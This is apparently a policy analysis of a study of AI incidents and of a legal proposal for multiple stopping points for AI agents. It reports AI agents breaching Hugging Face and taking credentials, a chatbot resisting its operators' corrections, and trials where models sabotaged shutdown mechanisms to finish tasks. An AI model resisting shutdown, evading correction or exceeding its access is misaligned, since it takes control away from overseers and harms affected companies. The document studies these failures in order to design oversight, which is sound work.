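There is a decent argument for the rule, since a legislature can make platforms take such images down, as the US Congress did in 2025 when it gave them 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. But Perez also notes in his coding rules that platforms cannot reliably screen this material before it appears, and he acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how one classifies these harms. The classification matters less to the pattern for physical harms and agents, because few deepfakes fall into those groups.

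### How far to trust the coding

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak support for the feasibility results.

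Agreement among the models does not guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they agreed, mostly hard ones, and corrected five on which they had all made the same mistake.

The 80% figure is fairly robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop, and resolving the doubtful cases the other way would raise the overall figure to about 86%.

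Neither check corrects for how the cases were selected. The database includes only failures that somebody reported. A company that quietly switches off a failing agent before it does damage will rarely appear there, so the study cannot show that 80% of dangerous systems go unstopped. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes are overrepresented compared with less visible failures.

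Perez also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems, rising from 18% for ordinary tools to 32% for agents. This may be because people are warier of autonomous systems, or because those systems are more dangerous. The classification of autonomy was among the least reliable in the study, and only 120 incidents involved agents.

Perez classes only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like a deliberate attempt to avoid being shut down. But the data end in May 2026, so they do not cover the intrusion into Hugging Face two months later.

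### What Hugging Face could and could not stop

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The company used its own AI to work out what happened. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an unnamed "AI agent framework".

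On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). It had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Perez, drawing on the later investigations, counts about 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI put its review under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026).

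Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to defend its own systems, so self-defence can be faster than an order. But it could only shut the agents out. It had no control over the model or the machines running it, so it could not have kept the agents from moving on to another company.

OpenAI had that control but took four days to trace the agents to itself. More stopping points would not have shortened that delay, but better logs and faster reporting might have.

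### Six places to cut

Perez lists these six points at which somebody can interrupt an agent:

| Stopping point | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions already issued |
| The connections to tools, such as email or payments | Deployer | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or host | The model, and the program if someone restarts it elsewhere |
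| The servers running the model | Developer | The program, with requests already sent to its tools |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The electricity | Power company or data centre | Copies at other sites |

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Stopping the model while the program keeps running might even cause damage by leaving a job half finished, for example if money leaves one account but is never recorded in the other.

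In July Hugging Face, as the target of the intrusion, acted at something like the second point. The intrusion also revealed a stopping point missing from Perez's list, the shared channel the agents used to coordinate. Closing such a channel might stop agents from working together while leaving each one running.

Perez found no AI law in force that covers the servers, chips or electricity a deployed system runs on. None provides for stopping a system at several points at once. A regulator can order "the system" stopped without knowing which companies have to do what.

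### What Perez would require

The law would require the companies that control these points to keep the ability to stop their part, and to use it when ordered. This duty is meant to address the technical gap in the incident study. Before launch, all the companies needed to carry out a stop would also agree on a binding plan for doing so.

A public authority could issue emergency orders to infrastructure companies when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The recipients might be hosts, companies that serve models, or gateways, which carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and give reasons. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. It would also set the conditions for restarting and name who could certify that the developer had met them. Anyone affected could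 ask for a prompt review.

Perez wants the authority to have more to act on than the developer's word. Deployers would see the developer's testing records and would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, whereas EU law requires them to tell the developer first. If a deployer made a credible report, the regulator would have to investigate and give a decision with reasons by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have enforceable rights to inspect models and get answers.

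The rest of the proposal assumes that some stops will fail. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep minimum services, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, running without the AI system. Certain risky actions by the agent would become final only after a delay, so that a person could still cancel a transfer or recover a deleted file. Essential records would be stored where the agent could not reach them.

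Equipment that an agent controls would also need a manual stop that anyone present could use. It helps only if people think to use it. After the death at the station near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the escalator stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. One case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but a campaign costs far less than redesigning an escalator.

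### A refusal involving three firms

Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for 400 pharmacies. The developer runs the model on its own servers. The program that carries out the model's instructions runs on a hosting company's machines, and a gateway company passes the orders to wholesalers. All three companies signed a plan before launch. The firms, times and deadlines are invented.

At 8 a.m. on a Monday, the agent begins cancelling insulin orders. Pharmacists immediately tell the regulator and the developer. By 10 a.m., the developer replies that the cancelled orders were duplicates and that it will not stop the agent. The regulator checks insulin stock at five pharmacies and finds that two will run out by Wednesday.

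At 11 a.m. the regulator orders the gateway to block this agent's cancellations. The gateway is the stopping point closest to the harm, and it can block the agent without affecting anyone else's traffic. Under the plan, it already holds each cancellation for four hours, so none of that morning's cancellations have reached a wholesaler. The host then copies the logs and shuts down the agent's server, while pharmacists order by telephone.

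The developer could start the program on another host that afternoon, but the gateway would still block its cancellations. The model would keep running, but this would hardly affect the pharmacies.

The regulator's order lasts 72 hours. To get it lifted, the developer must rerun last month's orders in front of an evaluator named in the regulator's order, without wrongly cancelling any insulin. The developer asks for a review instead and loses. By Thursday morning it still has not run the test, so the regulator renews the order based on new stock figures. The developer passes the test the following week, the evaluator certifies the result, and the gateway lifts the block.

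The stop succeeds because the developer does not control the gateway. If the developer delivered orders from its own data centre, the regulator could act only on the chips and the electricity, and would otherwise depend on whatever the wholesalers could do to protect themselves. Perez's plan is therefore weakest against the largest developers, which own the most layers.

Extra stopping points also help only when any one of them can end the harm alone. Suppose three firms each obey an order promptly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The order works 99.9% of the time if any one firm can end the harm, but 73% of the time if all three must act.

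### Mistaken orders and concentrated power

A wrongful stop might be easier to obtain under this scheme than under one aimed at the developer. The gateway and the host have little reason to contest an order against another company's agent, and a nervous host might shut down more than the order requires. The developer's right to a review is therefore more important when the order goes to other companies. Perez criticises existing laws for leaving unclear who is liable for a wrongful stop, but he does not propose compensation for one or say how many days a "short" period is.

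An agency that can instruct hosts and gateways could also cut off a company the government dislikes without dealing with that company directly. The order against Fable would have fallen short of Perez's rules because it had no expiry date or restart conditions. But Perez does not require the authority to publish its reasons, and reasons that only the recipient sees are a weak check on political misuse.

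Dividing the power among agencies would make it harder to abuse but also harder to use. Perez points out that someone has to stay in contact with each company, decide the order of the steps and confirm that every part has stopped. It might be better to let one agency issue the first order and take charge of the emergency, and to require a second body to approve any renewal so that a long suspension would need more support.

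### Orders from impostors

Letting more people order a stop gives an attacker more people to impersonate. A company that receives an order needs to know who sent it and whether that person may order this particular stop. For example, a medicines regulator's genuine signature should not be enough to shut down a bank's agent.

The agent should have no part in either check. Some agents obey too readily, like the one that gave its administrator rights to a stranger, and others resist being shut down. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, where a developer puts its standing orders, made most of the models more likely to resist. These tests were contrived, and the rate of resistance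 was about 16% on a benchmark built from everyday situations. Even so, a written instruction is not a reliable way to make an agent allow shutdown.

For the pharmacies, the gateway could keep a list of officials allowed to block medicine orders, check the digital signature on the stop order, and call the regulator back on a number agreed in advance. These checks would take a few minutes, which is acceptable for insulin but too slow for an attack that spreads in seconds.

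Attackers may also target the stopping mechanism itself. In 2017 malware later named Triton accidentally shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant, and investigators found it only because of that shutdown. It was built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. An emergency channel to every large host would be at least as attractive to attackers.

### When the firms are in different countries

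If the gateway is in Singapore and the regulator is in Italy, the gateway may ignore the regulator's order, or its own government may forbid it to obey. Perez notes that courts disagree about worldwide orders and leaves the problem outside the scope of his article.

Companies might cooperate anyway, as they did against the Conficker worm. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates internet addresses, convened that voluntary group. Its members all wanted to stop the worm and had little to lose by trying. A company has much more to lose if it stops a paying customer's agent at a foreign regulator's request, and a developer that refuses to suspend its system can look for the one host or gateway that will not cooperate.

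The plan signed before launch is probably the best answer. As a condition of sale, Italy could require every company in the chain, wherever it is, to agree by contract to obey any authenticated Italian order about Italian customers. The EU's AI Act already requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical help the developer needs to comply, so a clause on stopping would be a modest addition. If the gateway then broke the contract, Italy could at least bar the agent from its market. The clause would not bind an attacker, or a company that never meant to sell in Italy.
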